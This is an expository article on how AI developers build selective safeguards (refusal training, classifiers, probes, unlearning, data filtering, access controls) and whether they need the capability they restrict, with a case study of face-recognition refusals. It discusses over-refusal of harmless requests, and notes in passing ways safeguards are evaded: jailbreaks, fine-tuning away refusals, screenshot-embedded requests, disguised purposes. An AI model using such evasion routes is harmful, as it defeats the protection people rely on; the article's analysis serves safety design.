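# Safeguards That Require the Capabilities They Restrict

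## How AI developers stop models from helping with harm

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm or makes harm less likely. Many safeguards are refusals. For example, an image generator refuses to make a fake photograph of a real politician taking a bribe, and a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a virus spread more easily between people. Developers want these refusals to be selective. The image generator should still draw invented politicians, and the chatbot should still help a student prepare for an exam on viruses or a laboratory develop a vaccine.

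A safeguard that blocks only harmful uses may need the capability it is meant to restrict. To block fake pictures of real people, a system may need to recognise whose face a picture shows, and that ability could also give a stalker a stranger's name. To find one dangerous question among a hundred ordinary ones about viruses, a system may need to understand a good deal of virology, which is the knowledge the developer was afraid of giving out. Leaving virology out altogether would avoid the problem, but a vaccine laboratory would then lose the system's help too. How serious the problem is depends on the stage of building or running the system at which the safeguard acts.

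### How a model gets its knowledge and its behaviour

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly the parts of its network influence one another. Training software sets these numbers automatically by showing the model examples, measuring its errors, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce those errors.

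Developers train models in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in order (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The first is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. A model predicts the next word of a virology paper more accurately if its weights encode facts about viruses, so pretraining stores those facts whether or not anyone wants them there. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them.

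Those habits come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. The developer may show the model good answers to imitate. Or people may rate the model's answers, and the training then rewards the kind they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot's polite, question-answering manner comes largely from fine-tuning.

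Image generators work similarly to text generators. One trained on enough captioned photographs of a politician can produce that politician's likeness, meaning a recognisable face, body or voice. A likeness in a scene that never happened is called a deepfake.

### Capability, knowledge and propensity

Talk about what a model "knows" or "will do" tends to run three things together, and arguments about safeguards go wrong when it does.

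Knowledge means precise facts or procedures stored in a model's weights, such as the temperature at which a laboratory grows a particular virus. A capability is what a system can do when it tries, whether or not it normally does it. Working out from a student's description why a virus culture died is a capability that draws on many pieces of knowledge and on general reasoning. A propensity is what a system tends to do. A chatbot that nearly always declines to discuss making viruses more contagious has a propensity to decline. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capabilities and propensities in almost the same words.

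A model might have knowledge without much capability, so that it recites a protocol correctly but is useless when a step fails. A model might also be highly capable but never show it because it always refuses. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of inability. To find out whether a chatbot could help with a pathogen, an evaluator has to get past the refusal or test a version of the model that does not refuse.

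Researchers can measure an AI system's capabilities (what it can do) better than its propensities (what it tends to do). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a formal model for propensities like the ones for capabilities, which compare a system's ability with a task's difficulty. The paper proposes such a model. The gap matters for safeguards because much of the protection in today's chatbots depends on their propensities.

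### Where each safeguard acts

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is data filtering, which removes text on a subject from the training data before pretraining so that the model never learns from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a guide from an association of leading AI developers, describes the usual tools: lists of forbidden terms, and classifiers trained to spot documents about, say, weaponising a pathogen. The filter has to find nearly all of these documents, because if enough remain, the model can still learn the capability. The developer then has to correct the data and train again at great expense.

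Filtering out a subject such as virology also removes beneficial knowledge along with harmful knowledge, because much science is dual-use, serving protective and harmful ends alike. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that models explain gene editing to schoolchildren and help graduate students with difficult laboratory procedures, and that some of the same knowledge could contribute to misuse.

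Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some of what it has learned. The developer assembles a forget set, which holds examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which holds examples of the knowledge to keep. Further training then lowers the model's performance on the forget set while maintaining it on the retain set. In *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish removal, which erases a capability, from suppression, which only hides it, and warn that methods intended to remove a capability sometimes only suppress it.

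In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with harmless requests paired with helpful answers, so that it learns to refuse only the harmful ones. They often add adversarial training, in which they write jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) and train the model to refuse those as well. Both methods target the model's propensity to help with harm. As Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out, refusal training guards against dangerous answers but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

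Other safeguards operate while the model is running. One is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs or outputs into allowed and disallowed. It can check the user's request before the model processes it, the model's answer before the user sees it, or both. Simple classifiers look for keywords. The stronger ones are themselves language models, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of them that are versions of Claude, the company's chatbot, with special instructions or extra training. When one of them flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer the chatbot's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply entirely. To detect images of child sexual abuse, the company also uses a cruder check that doesn't require understanding what a picture shows. It computes a short digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture and looks it up in a database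 of known material.

As a model processes a request, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the words. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a coefficient learned from examples, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a set value. This takes little extra computation, because the main model has already computed the activations. A probe for dangerous virology can work only if the model's activations differ between dangerous and harmless questions. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a company blog post, lists Google's Gemini among the services whose providers have publicly discussed linear probes.

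Providers can also apply safeguards to accounts, such as verifying identities, blocking users from certain countries, reserving some functions for vetted researchers, and watching for suspicious patterns that no single message would reveal. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who had reportedly evaded geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off because of that pattern, without knowing whether they meant any harm.

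Most developers combine several of these safeguards, a strategy called defence-in-depth. If two safeguards each miss a tenth of harmful requests, and their misses are unrelated, together they would miss only a hundredth. But a refusal-trained model and a classifier built from the same model might well fail on the same disguised request, in which case the second layer adds little.

### Missed harms and false refusals

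Any safeguard that sorts requests can let a harmful request through, which is a missed harm, or turn away a harmless one, which is a false refusal. For example, a chatbot that tells a vaccine researcher how to build a weapon has missed a harm, while refusing to tell a biology student how vaccines work is a false refusal.

Safeguards that miss fewer harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones. A classifier, for example, typically scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer picks. Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology questions in a week, of which 100 are harmful. With a low threshold, the classifier catches 90 of the harmful questions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000. With a higher threshold, it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000, but catches only 60 of the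 harmful ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false refusals than correct ones.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier whose scores separate the two groups more cleanly, and such a classifier may need knowledge of the subject it restricts.

Refusal training has no adjustable setting of this sort, but it has the same difficulty. The developer can train the model on only a sample of harmful requests and has to hope that it generalizes to the right cases. Sometimes the model refuses harmless requests too. Siddiqui and colleagues list this over-refusal among the method's known side effects.

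Some requests cannot be classified as harmful or harmless from their text alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user asking about the key weaknesses of national plans for responding to biological threats. A health official and a terrorist could ask this in the same words. Better analysis of the text would not tell them apart, but an account check might. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users can also split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, or spread the steps over several accounts.

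How a developer should balance missed harmful requests against false refusals depends on the harm. Missing a single request about a pathogen could, in the worst case, contribute to mass death, which is a reason to accept many false refusals. The worst case for a picture of a politician is less severe, and blocking too many of these pictures can suppress satire, which has long used real people's faces.

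### Hosted models and open-weight models

Everything so far assumes a hosted model, whose weights stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Users send requests through an app or through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests. Every request has to pass any classifiers, probes and account checks the provider uses. If a new jailbreak appears, the provider can change the safeguards for all users at once.

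An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and alter. This lets researchers inspect the model, hospitals run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and small companies or speakers of minority languages adapt it at a fraction of the cost of training their own. But the person who downloads the model also decides what runs alongside it. They can leave out an outside classifier, because it is a separate program, and they can also leave out a probe, even though it reads the model's internal activations. The developer has no account to suspend and cannot recall the copies or force anyone to install a repair.

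Data filtering, unlearning and refusal training are built into a model's weights, so they remain in place when someone downloads the model. But that user can then keep training it. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance can remove refusals, and fine-tuning on virology texts can restore some of what a filter left out. Tamper resistance measures how much further training it takes to restore a suppressed capability. Siddiqui and colleagues regard control of the training data as the most robust defence for open-weight models, because it leaves no hidden capability to uncover and the user must teach the model from scratch.

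Altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the same international assessment.

Hosted models share some of the risks of open-weight models. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, which an attacker can use to try to weaken its refusals without having the weights. The weights could also be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but a thief would have the same access as someone who downloads an open model, without any safeguards the developer had kept outside the weights. The stolen model would quite possibly be more capable than an open one.

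## The argument that a safeguard needs the capability it restricts

Three premises lead to the conclusion that a selective safeguard depends on the capability it restricts:

1. Selective refusal sorts requests into harmful ones, which the system declines, and harmless ones, which it answers.
2. Sorting them needs information about what makes a request harmful.
3. That information is part of the restricted capability.

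If all three are true, any system that refuses selectively has some of the restricted capability, either in the main model or in a classifier alongside it. Its refusals are then capability-dependent, meaning that they stop working if the capability is removed.

In the strong form of the conclusion, a safeguard needs the whole capability it restricts, so anything able to refuse help with a bioweapon could also help build one. In the weak form, a safeguard needs only some of the knowledge or skill that goes into the capability, which might be far too little to cause harm. The three premises support only the weak form. The strong form would also require evidence that the part a safeguard needs is most of the capability or is dangerous by itself.

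### Why sorting takes information

The premise that selective refusal sorts requests is nearly true by definition. A chatbot that declines some questions about viruses and answers others has sorted them, whatever mechanism it used. Developers can move the sorting to another stage, but this does not eliminate it. A classifier can sort answers, an account check sorts people, and a data filter sorts documents months before anyone asks a question.

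A little probability shows why sorting needs information. Write P(refuse | harmful) for the share of harmful requests that a system refuses, and P(refuse | harmless) for the share of harmless ones. Suppose the system's decision is statistically independent of harm, so that learning whether a request is harmful would not help anyone predict the decision. By the definition of independence,

P(refuse and harmful) = P(refuse) × P(harmful).

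Dividing both sides by P(harmful) gives P(refuse | harmful) = P(refuse). The same step for harmless requests gives P(refuse | harmless) = P(refuse). Such a system therefore refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, however often it refuses overall.

This proves slightly less than the premise states. Any signal that correlates with harm will separate the two rates, even if it has nothing to do with what makes a request harmful. If most people seeking weapons help wrote at night, a filter based on the time of day would do better than chance, but a person who learned about the filter would write in the morning. Someone who wants help making a virus more contagious can change the time, tone and wording of the request, but the answer must still help make a virus more contagious. The premise is therefore well supported when people try to get around a safeguard, because the signals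 that keep working are the ones tied to the harm itself.

How much information a safeguard needs depends on how rare harm is. Take 10,000 requests on one subject, of which 100 are harmful:

| Rule | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) | Harmful share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse half of all requests at random | about 50 | about 4,950 | 1% |
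| Refuse everything on the subject | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Use a discriminator that catches 95% of harm and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest | 95 | 495 | 16% |

Refusing every request on a subject takes only domain recognition, the ability to tell that a request belongs to the subject. Of the requests this policy blocks, 1 per cent are harmful, the same share as if it had picked requests within the subject at random. The discriminator lets five harmful requests through, but it also allows 9,405 harmless ones that blanket refusal would block.

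Even so, about five in six of the discriminator's refusals affect people who meant no harm. The odds that a refused request was harmful equal the odds before screening, here 1 to 99, multiplied by the ratio of the refusal rate for harmful requests to the rate for harmless ones, here 95 to 5, or 19. This gives odds of 19 to 99. For half of the refusals to be correct, the ratio would have to be 99, so a discriminator that still refused 95 per cent of harmful requests could refuse only about 1 per cent of harmless ones. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the ratio would have to be about ten times higher.

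Domain recognition looks much better to the company than to the biologist. If the 10,000 requests are part of a million on all subjects, and the other 990,000 are harmless, refusing the whole subject stops every harmful request on the service and turns away just under 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Those harmless requests all come from people who work on or study the subject, and who now get no help with it.

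### Information that is not in the request

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, considers whether a chatbot should answer a user's question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunologist and someone trying to get a virus past the immune system could ask this question in the same words.

In these cases, sorting still requires information, but about the person asking. Wybitul proposes that a chatbot refuse such questions by default and answer them, category by category, for users who have proved who they are. An identity check might be enough for questions about gene-editing protocols, while questions about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. The chatbot would disregard what users merely say about their jobs, because anyone can make that up.

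A program can check certificates without any information about viruses, so for this part of the work, the premise that the information belongs to the restricted capability is false. The system must still decide which answers fall into which category, and finer categories require more knowledge of biology. A certificate also shows only that its holder is qualified, and a qualified person can mean harm. The check shuts out honest researchers in countries that issue no such certificate, a problem Wybitul would handle with manual approval.

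### Recognising a subject, judging a request and doing the harm

Whether a safeguard's information really is part of the restricted capability depends on which of three abilities the safeguard uses.

Recognizing a question's domain requires the least capability. Words like "capsid" and "plaque assay" mark a question as virology even to someone who cannot define them. A list of such words, or a small classifier trained on textbook chapters, will usually identify the domain, and neither would help a terrorist.

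Within-domain discrimination means telling harmful requests from harmless ones within the same subject. Two questions about growing a virus in cells might share nearly every word, even though one comes from a vaccine project and the other would help make the virus more dangerous. To tell them apart from their content, a reader has to know enough virology to understand what each step is for and what it leads to. Some of that knowledge would also be useful to an attacker.

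Carrying out a harm usually takes much more than recognizing it, including the right quantities, timing and materials, and the skill to work out why a step failed. A bank clerk, for example, can spot a forged note without being able to print one. In a technical subject like virology, a safeguard may likewise need only the ability to recognize harm, so the strong form of the argument looks false there.

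Judging whether an act is allowed sometimes takes less capability than performing it, but with face recognition the two can require the same capability. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on a version of GPT-4 that accepted images, left open whether a model should name public figures such as Alan Turing from their photographs. A system that named Turing but declined to name a stranger would have to tell famous faces from unknown ones, which is already face recognition. It might only need to recognise famous people, and could treat every face it failed to match as a stranger's. If it also had to name some private people but not others, such as only a user's relatives, it would need to recognise private people too.

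Some of the capabilities a safeguard needs have no special connection with the harm it is meant to prevent. GPT-4V's testers found that users could put a forbidden request into a screenshot, where software that scans typed text would not detect it. OpenAI concluded that it had to rely on the model's own vision to catch such requests. It also added a separate program that read any text in an uploaded picture and passed it to the existing text filters. With both the model's training and the added filters, the system refused every request in a test set of screenshots. The missing capability was reading text in images, which nobody wanted to restrict. Wybitul describes the general problem as a capability gap, which arises because providers often screen a strong model with a weaker one to save time, and attackers can then write requests that only the strong model understands.

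### GPT-4V and the symbols it did not know

The same system card describes an early case in which refusals failed, seemingly because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. OpenAI had asked outside experts to attack GPT-4V before its release. The model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it might not refuse if the user gave a less familiar name, such as "Totenwaffen", or a symbol instead of a name. When given a picture of certain hate figures or groups without a name, it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising them. When shown a Templar Cross, it explained the symbol's medieval meaning but missed its modern use by American hate groups.

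These are testers' observations, without counts, so they do not show how often the model failed. The failures also need not all have come from ignorance. OpenAI may have trained the refusals mainly on famous names, so the model could have recognised an obscure group and still not refused. The poems fit either explanation. The Templar Cross is better evidence of ignorance, because the model tried to explain the symbol and gave only half its meaning.

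Refusing to produce this kind of harmful content takes more specialised knowledge than producing it. Any model that can write verse can write a rousing song about an emblem a user uploads. If the emblem belongs to an extremist group, the song is propaganda whether or not the model recognises the emblem, but the model has to recognise it to refuse for that reason. Deleting everything about extremist groups from the training data would therefore remove the knowledge needed to refuse while leaving the ability to write the song. With viruses, the same deletion would at least remove some of the content that makes an answer dangerous, and experiments have since examined how it affects models' refusals.

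The argument is therefore strongest where causing harm takes only general skill and a fact the user can supply, and the safeguard needs that fact too. It is also strong where recognising something is itself the harmful act, as with identifying people by their faces. It is weaker for harms that take long expert work, because a safeguard can work with much less knowledge than an attacker needs.

### Older versions of the argument

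The strong form of this argument is about 2,400 years old. In Book I of the *Republic* (333e–334b; trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Polemarchus has concluded that a just man is useful chiefly for keeping money safe. Socrates replies that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, that whoever knows best how to guard against a disease is also best at passing it on unnoticed, and that a good guardian of an army is also good at stealing a march on the enemy. He concludes that a just man who is expert at guarding money must also be expert at stealing it, and Polemarchus admits that he no longer knows what he meant.

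The strong form of the argument is that everyone who can guard against a harm can also cause it. Readers have long doubted this claim. Shorey's note calls the fallacy intentional. Nawar (2021), in *Dynamic Modalities and Teleological Agency*, finds it unclear whether Socrates means the claim seriously, and objects that boxing has always had both bruisers and featherweights, so skill at hitting and skill at avoiding hits don't always go together. It is also hard to see what the opposing skill would be for making shoes or doing sums.

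Nawar finds a more convincing example in another Plato dialogue, the *Hippias Minor*. To lie reliably, a person has to know the truth, since an ignorant liar might say something true by accident. Honesty and lying are opposite skills that use the same fact, whereas hitting and dodging have no single fact in common, and a person can train one without the other.

In *Metaphysics* IX.2, Aristotle gives a reason why the same knowledge might produce opposite results. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease. Knowing medicine means having an account of health, and because disease is the lack of health, the same account covers both. But it covers health directly and disease only by negation. A doctor who knows disease as the absence of health can tell that a patient is ill. It doesn't follow that the doctor knows how to cause a disease such as plague, so Aristotle's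 reason supports the weak form better than the strong one.

Knowledge alone also neither heals nor harms. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) argues against the common reading that the medical art is itself a power to heal and to harm. On its account, the art lets the doctor understand both health and disease, but the doctor also needs a desire or a choice to produce either in a patient. An AI model's capabilities are distinct from its propensities in the same way.

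The modern version of the argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that nothing can control a system well without containing a model of it. A regulator is anything that holds an outcome steady against disturbances. The usual example, also used in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, is a thermostat, with random changes in the outside temperature as the disturbance.

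Call the state of the system S, the regulator's action R and the outcome Z, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as it can be. Entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as outcomes scatter.

All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and lower its entropy, which is impossible if the regulator is already optimal. The regulator may therefore as well settle on one action for each state. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, R = h(S), and this is all that "model"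 means in the theorem.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem does little to show that a regulator needs a model of the system it regulates. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system, and that a regulator which copied its input would count as a model. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* imagines a golf green so steeply shaped that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's position, because a constant is a function of anything, but it carries no information about the hole. The proof also shows only that, where good regulators exist, at least one is a model in this sense. Conant and Ashby allowed for optimal regulators that are not models, and called them unnecessarily complex. *A "good regulator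 theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life researchers have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model.

Applied to refusals, the theorem supports only the premise about information. Let S be the request, R the choice to refuse or answer, and Z whether harm follows. A system that refuses everything gets the same outcome every time, so the outcome's entropy is zero, and by the theorem's standard the system counts as a model of the requests, just as the fixed putter counts as a model of the hole. If Z instead records whether each decision was right, the simplest perfect safeguard's decision is a function of the request that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The proof doesn't require the safeguard to know more virology than it needs to give that yes-or-no answer.

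Wentworth also works out when a regulator must build a model. This is the case when the regulator acts optimally, receives information in at least two batches, is penalized for everything it stores in between, and faces later information that could set it many different tasks. What it stores must then amount to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states. A general chatbot is roughly in this position, since training fills its weights before anyone knows what users will ask, but a filter that decides one fixed question is not. To the extent that the analogy holds, a chatbot needs a rich model of virology to answer questions about virology, and would need it even if it never refused one.

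### Designs that avoid the dependence

A developer who does not want a safeguard to hold dangerous knowledge can choose one that needs less of it.

Blanket refusal, which declines every request of an easily recognised kind, only requires the model to recognise the topic. OpenAI used it in GPT-4V for questions that a photograph cannot answer, such as what personality type the person pictured has. The model could decline these questions without judging personality, and it declined all of them in OpenAI's internal tests after training. OpenAI called the approach conservative and hoped to relax it for low-risk questions.

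A rule that refuses every request of a given kind also blocks the harmless ones, 9,900 of them in the worked example. Wybitul estimates from published figures on how people use Anthropic's chatbot that a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. Wybitul proposes that the rule ask for verification instead of refusing outright, which would further reduce the burden on people who can get verified. The estimate is an average over all users, however, and a virologist would meet the rule many times a day.

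A system with an allowlist does only what someone has listed and declines everything else by default. A vaccination clinic, for example, could run a chatbot that answers forty approved questions with forty approved texts. The chatbot doesn't need to know what makes a question dangerous, because the doctor who wrote the list has already made that judgment. But a person then has to keep the list up to date, and the chatbot will fail patients who ask a question that isn't on it or who word an approved question unexpectedly. If the clinic lets the chatbot accept questions that are close enough in meaning, the chatbot has to judge which differences matter, so it again needs the ability to tell safe questions from dangerous ones.

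Exact matching stores items that people have already judged harmful and blocks only those. The fingerprint check for images of child sexual abuse works like this. False refusals are very rare, because a harmless picture almost never has the same fingerprint as a stored one. The check often misses harmful images, because it catches nothing new. With a strict fingerprint, changing a single pixel is enough to evade it. Looser fingerprints still match after cropping or compression, but produce some false matches.

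Exact matching therefore works well for files that circulate as copies but badly for questions, which people phrase in their own words. If 20 of the 100 harmful requests in the worked example were jailbreaks pasted unchanged from a website, a stored list could block those 20 but almost none of the others. Exact matching can't catch a newly generated fake photograph, because no earlier copy exists to put on the list.

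## Refusing to identify people from their faces

Here the developer wants to restrict the ability to recognise people from their faces. Someone who photographs a woman on a train and learns her name can often find her workplace with an ordinary web search. Whether a system must recognise faces in order to refuse depends on whom, if anyone, it is still allowed to name.

### How a face recogniser works

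A dedicated face recogniser works in stages. A detector first finds the faces in a picture, without determining whose they are. A second program rotates and scales each face so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a fixed-length list of numbers also called an embedding or a faceprint. In 2026 the phone app for Meta's smart glasses contained a separate model for each of these steps, according to Gadget Review's *Meta's AI Glasses Companion App Hides A Complete Face Recognition System*. The digital-rights organisation EFF examined the app and found that its templates were 2,048 numbers long.

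Engineers do not choose what each number measures. They train the network on many photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare templates a and b, a program typically calculates their cosine similarity,

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the program reports a match. A higher threshold means fewer false matches, in which the program takes two people for one, but more missed matches, for example when someone has aged or turned their head.

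The names are stored in a gallery, a list of templates with a name beside each, rather than in the network. Because the network has learned to compare faces in general, an operator can enrol a new person from a single photograph without retraining it. Gadget Review describes a test in which researchers loaded the philosopher Michel Foucault's template into Meta's app, which then recognised his portrait.

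A recogniser that works well with a short gallery can fail with a long one. Suppose it wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of different people, and its errors are independent. A stranger then has a 1 − 0.999^N chance of matching at least one of N people in the gallery, which is about 2 per cent for 20 friends and 63 per cent for 1,000 people. In a gallery of a million, a stranger would match about a thousand people.

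### How general models come to name people

A chatbot that accepts pictures can name some people even though nobody built it to. One part of the model turns the picture into numbers, which the language model processes together with the user's text. Captions on the web often name the people pictured, so a model that learns to predict captions also learns to connect Barack Obama's face with his name. A developer can't simply delete that connection from the weights the way the operator of a face recognition system can delete an entry from its gallery.

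A model learns a face well only if many captioned pictures of it exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not people with few pictures online. GPT-4 therefore fell far short of Clearview AI and PimEyes, which are built to find people by their faces. A general model can also work out who someone is from a name badge or a football shirt, and could still do so even if it could not recognise any faces.

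General models are much worse than dedicated recognisers at comparing faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave pairs of photographs to 27 openly available models and asked whether both showed the same person. Each test had 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Nine models averaged within half a point of that. The best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, averaged 81.1 per cent across six tests, against 97.3 per cent for a dedicated recogniser. The gap was widest on a test with photographs taken decades apart, where they scored 66.0 and 98.3 per cent.

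Larger models did not close the gap. The model InternVL3 averaged 72.6 per cent with 38 billion weights and 72.1 per cent with 8 billion. The best general model scored 60.4 per cent on faces labelled African in one dataset and 76.7 per cent on those labelled Caucasian, while the dedicated recogniser scored above 98 per cent on both. In a later paper with the same title, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) call the fairness of general models across demographic groups largely unexplored.

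These results cover only open models, because the licences on the photographs ruled out testing commercial ones. They also measure how well a model compares faces, which is a different skill from naming the person shown. A model that is poor at matching two photographs of a stranger may still be able to name a president.

### Three policies and what each requires

A developer can let a system name nobody, only public figures, or only people the user has enrolled.

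| Policy | What the system must do | What it could do without the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Name nobody | Detect a face and notice that the user wants an identity | Name whoever it learned in pretraining, possibly nobody |
| Name public figures only | Recognise public figures and treat everyone else as unknown | Name public figures and any private people it happens to know |
| Name enrolled people only | Make a template of each face and compare it with a short list | Name anyone whose template somebody adds |

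A blanket refusal to name anyone from their face would work just as well in a system that could not tell any two faces apart. The developer could even blur every face before the model receives the picture, which requires only a face detector. The Decoder describes an early GPT-4 service that blurred faces and did not describe people, but still described their surroundings. Blurring is more secure than a trained refusal because the model never receives the face, but it also prevents the model from telling a user whether someone is smiling.

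A model that names only public figures has to recognise them and decide who counts as one. A senator clearly counts, but the answer is less clear for a village councillor or a crime victim whose picture was in the newspapers for a week. In practice, training data determines part of this line, because a general model can't name people it never learned to recognise. But the number of photographs of someone online is a poor guide to whether they have accepted public attention, and the line moves whenever a developer trains a new model on more pictures. Mistakes could also harm private people, for example if a false match gave a politician's name to a man at a protest who looks similar.

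A system that names only enrolled people still needs a complete face recogniser. To tell that a passer-by is not on the list, it has to make a template of their face and compare it with the stored ones. It therefore processes the faces of people it is supposed to leave alone, if only for a moment. Here the strong form of the argument is nearly true, because the safeguard uses the same recognition that a stalker would want. Strangers are protected because the list is short, but whoever controls the list can add people to it.

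### GPT-4V's refusals in 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4V, it wanted the model to refuse requests to identify anyone in a picture or to say whether two pictures showed the same person. One reason was legal. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that the company was concerned about places where the law requires consent for using biometric data (measurements of the body, such as face templates).

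OpenAI tested the refusals on public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and used pictures of employees to represent semi-private and private individuals. It found it could make the model refuse more than 98 per cent of the time and reduce its accuracy to 0 per cent.

OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so a model that recognised nobody but guessed every time would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. The model's zero accuracy therefore probably reflects refusals, which are poor evidence that it was unable to identify people. In the same document, OpenAI charted how well the model could pick a person out of several pictures after seeing a reference photograph, and how well it could name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture.

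The capability was therefore hidden but still present, at least for famous people. The refusals may have hidden much less ability to identify the employees, most of whom probably had few photographs online.

A developer who found a way to remove this hidden capability could keep the refusals, because a model can refuse to name anyone without it. OpenAI's figures come from its own test questions, and the refusal rate could be lower among users determined to get a name.

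### What the refusals cost blind users

Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision, used GPT-4V in an app that describes users' photographs. Its pilot began in March 2023 with nearly 200 testers. By September it had 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day.

The testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces of people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that a sighted person gets this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester wrote gratefully about descriptions of family members, including some who had died. OpenAI decided to work on letting the app describe faces without naming anyone, and said it hoped to find a way for blind people to identify others "just like sighted people do".

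A description only partly replaces a name. A blind guest at a wedding might learn from one that a tall man with a grey beard is walking over, but not that he is her uncle. If she could see, she would recognise him because she already knows him. Recognising a relative this way is closer to naming enrolled people than to searching for strangers.

Allowing GPT-4V to name people would not have been enough to give blind users this ability, because the model would not have learned in pretraining what most users' friends and relatives look like. The rule against comparing two pictures mattered more, because it ruled out a feature that could have let users supply those pictures themselves. OpenAI had already tested the ability such a feature would have used, which was finding a person from a reference photograph.

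Such a feature would have to be accurate, because a blind user can't check a name by looking. One Be My Eyes tester said the app had "very confidently" reported a menu item that did not exist. The same kind of mistake about who was at the front door could be dangerous. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's results suggest that a dedicated recogniser with a short gallery would make far fewer such mistakes than the open general models they tested.

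### Which chatbots name public figures

Developers have since adopted different policies. In mid-2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name Barack Obama from a photograph of his 2008 campaign. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Mistral's Small 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL all named him. All six models had probably learned to recognize Obama, because pictures of him are so common on the web, so the difference most likely came from fine-tuning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies barred users from compromising other people's privacy, a rule that does not obviously cover a president at a public event.

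Gemini also named four actors in costume, in the right order, on a film poster released after its training data ended. It could not have memorised the poster's caption. A cast list might have supplied the names but not their order on the poster, so the model probably recognised the actors' faces.

Telling a model not to disclose information about people often doesn't stop it. *Safe LLaVA* (2026) reports that most models still disclosed physical traits such as age, eye colour and weight after explicit instructions not to. The tests did not involve names, but they suggest that developers who want models to reliably withhold information about people have to train them to refuse.

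### Face recognition in smart glasses

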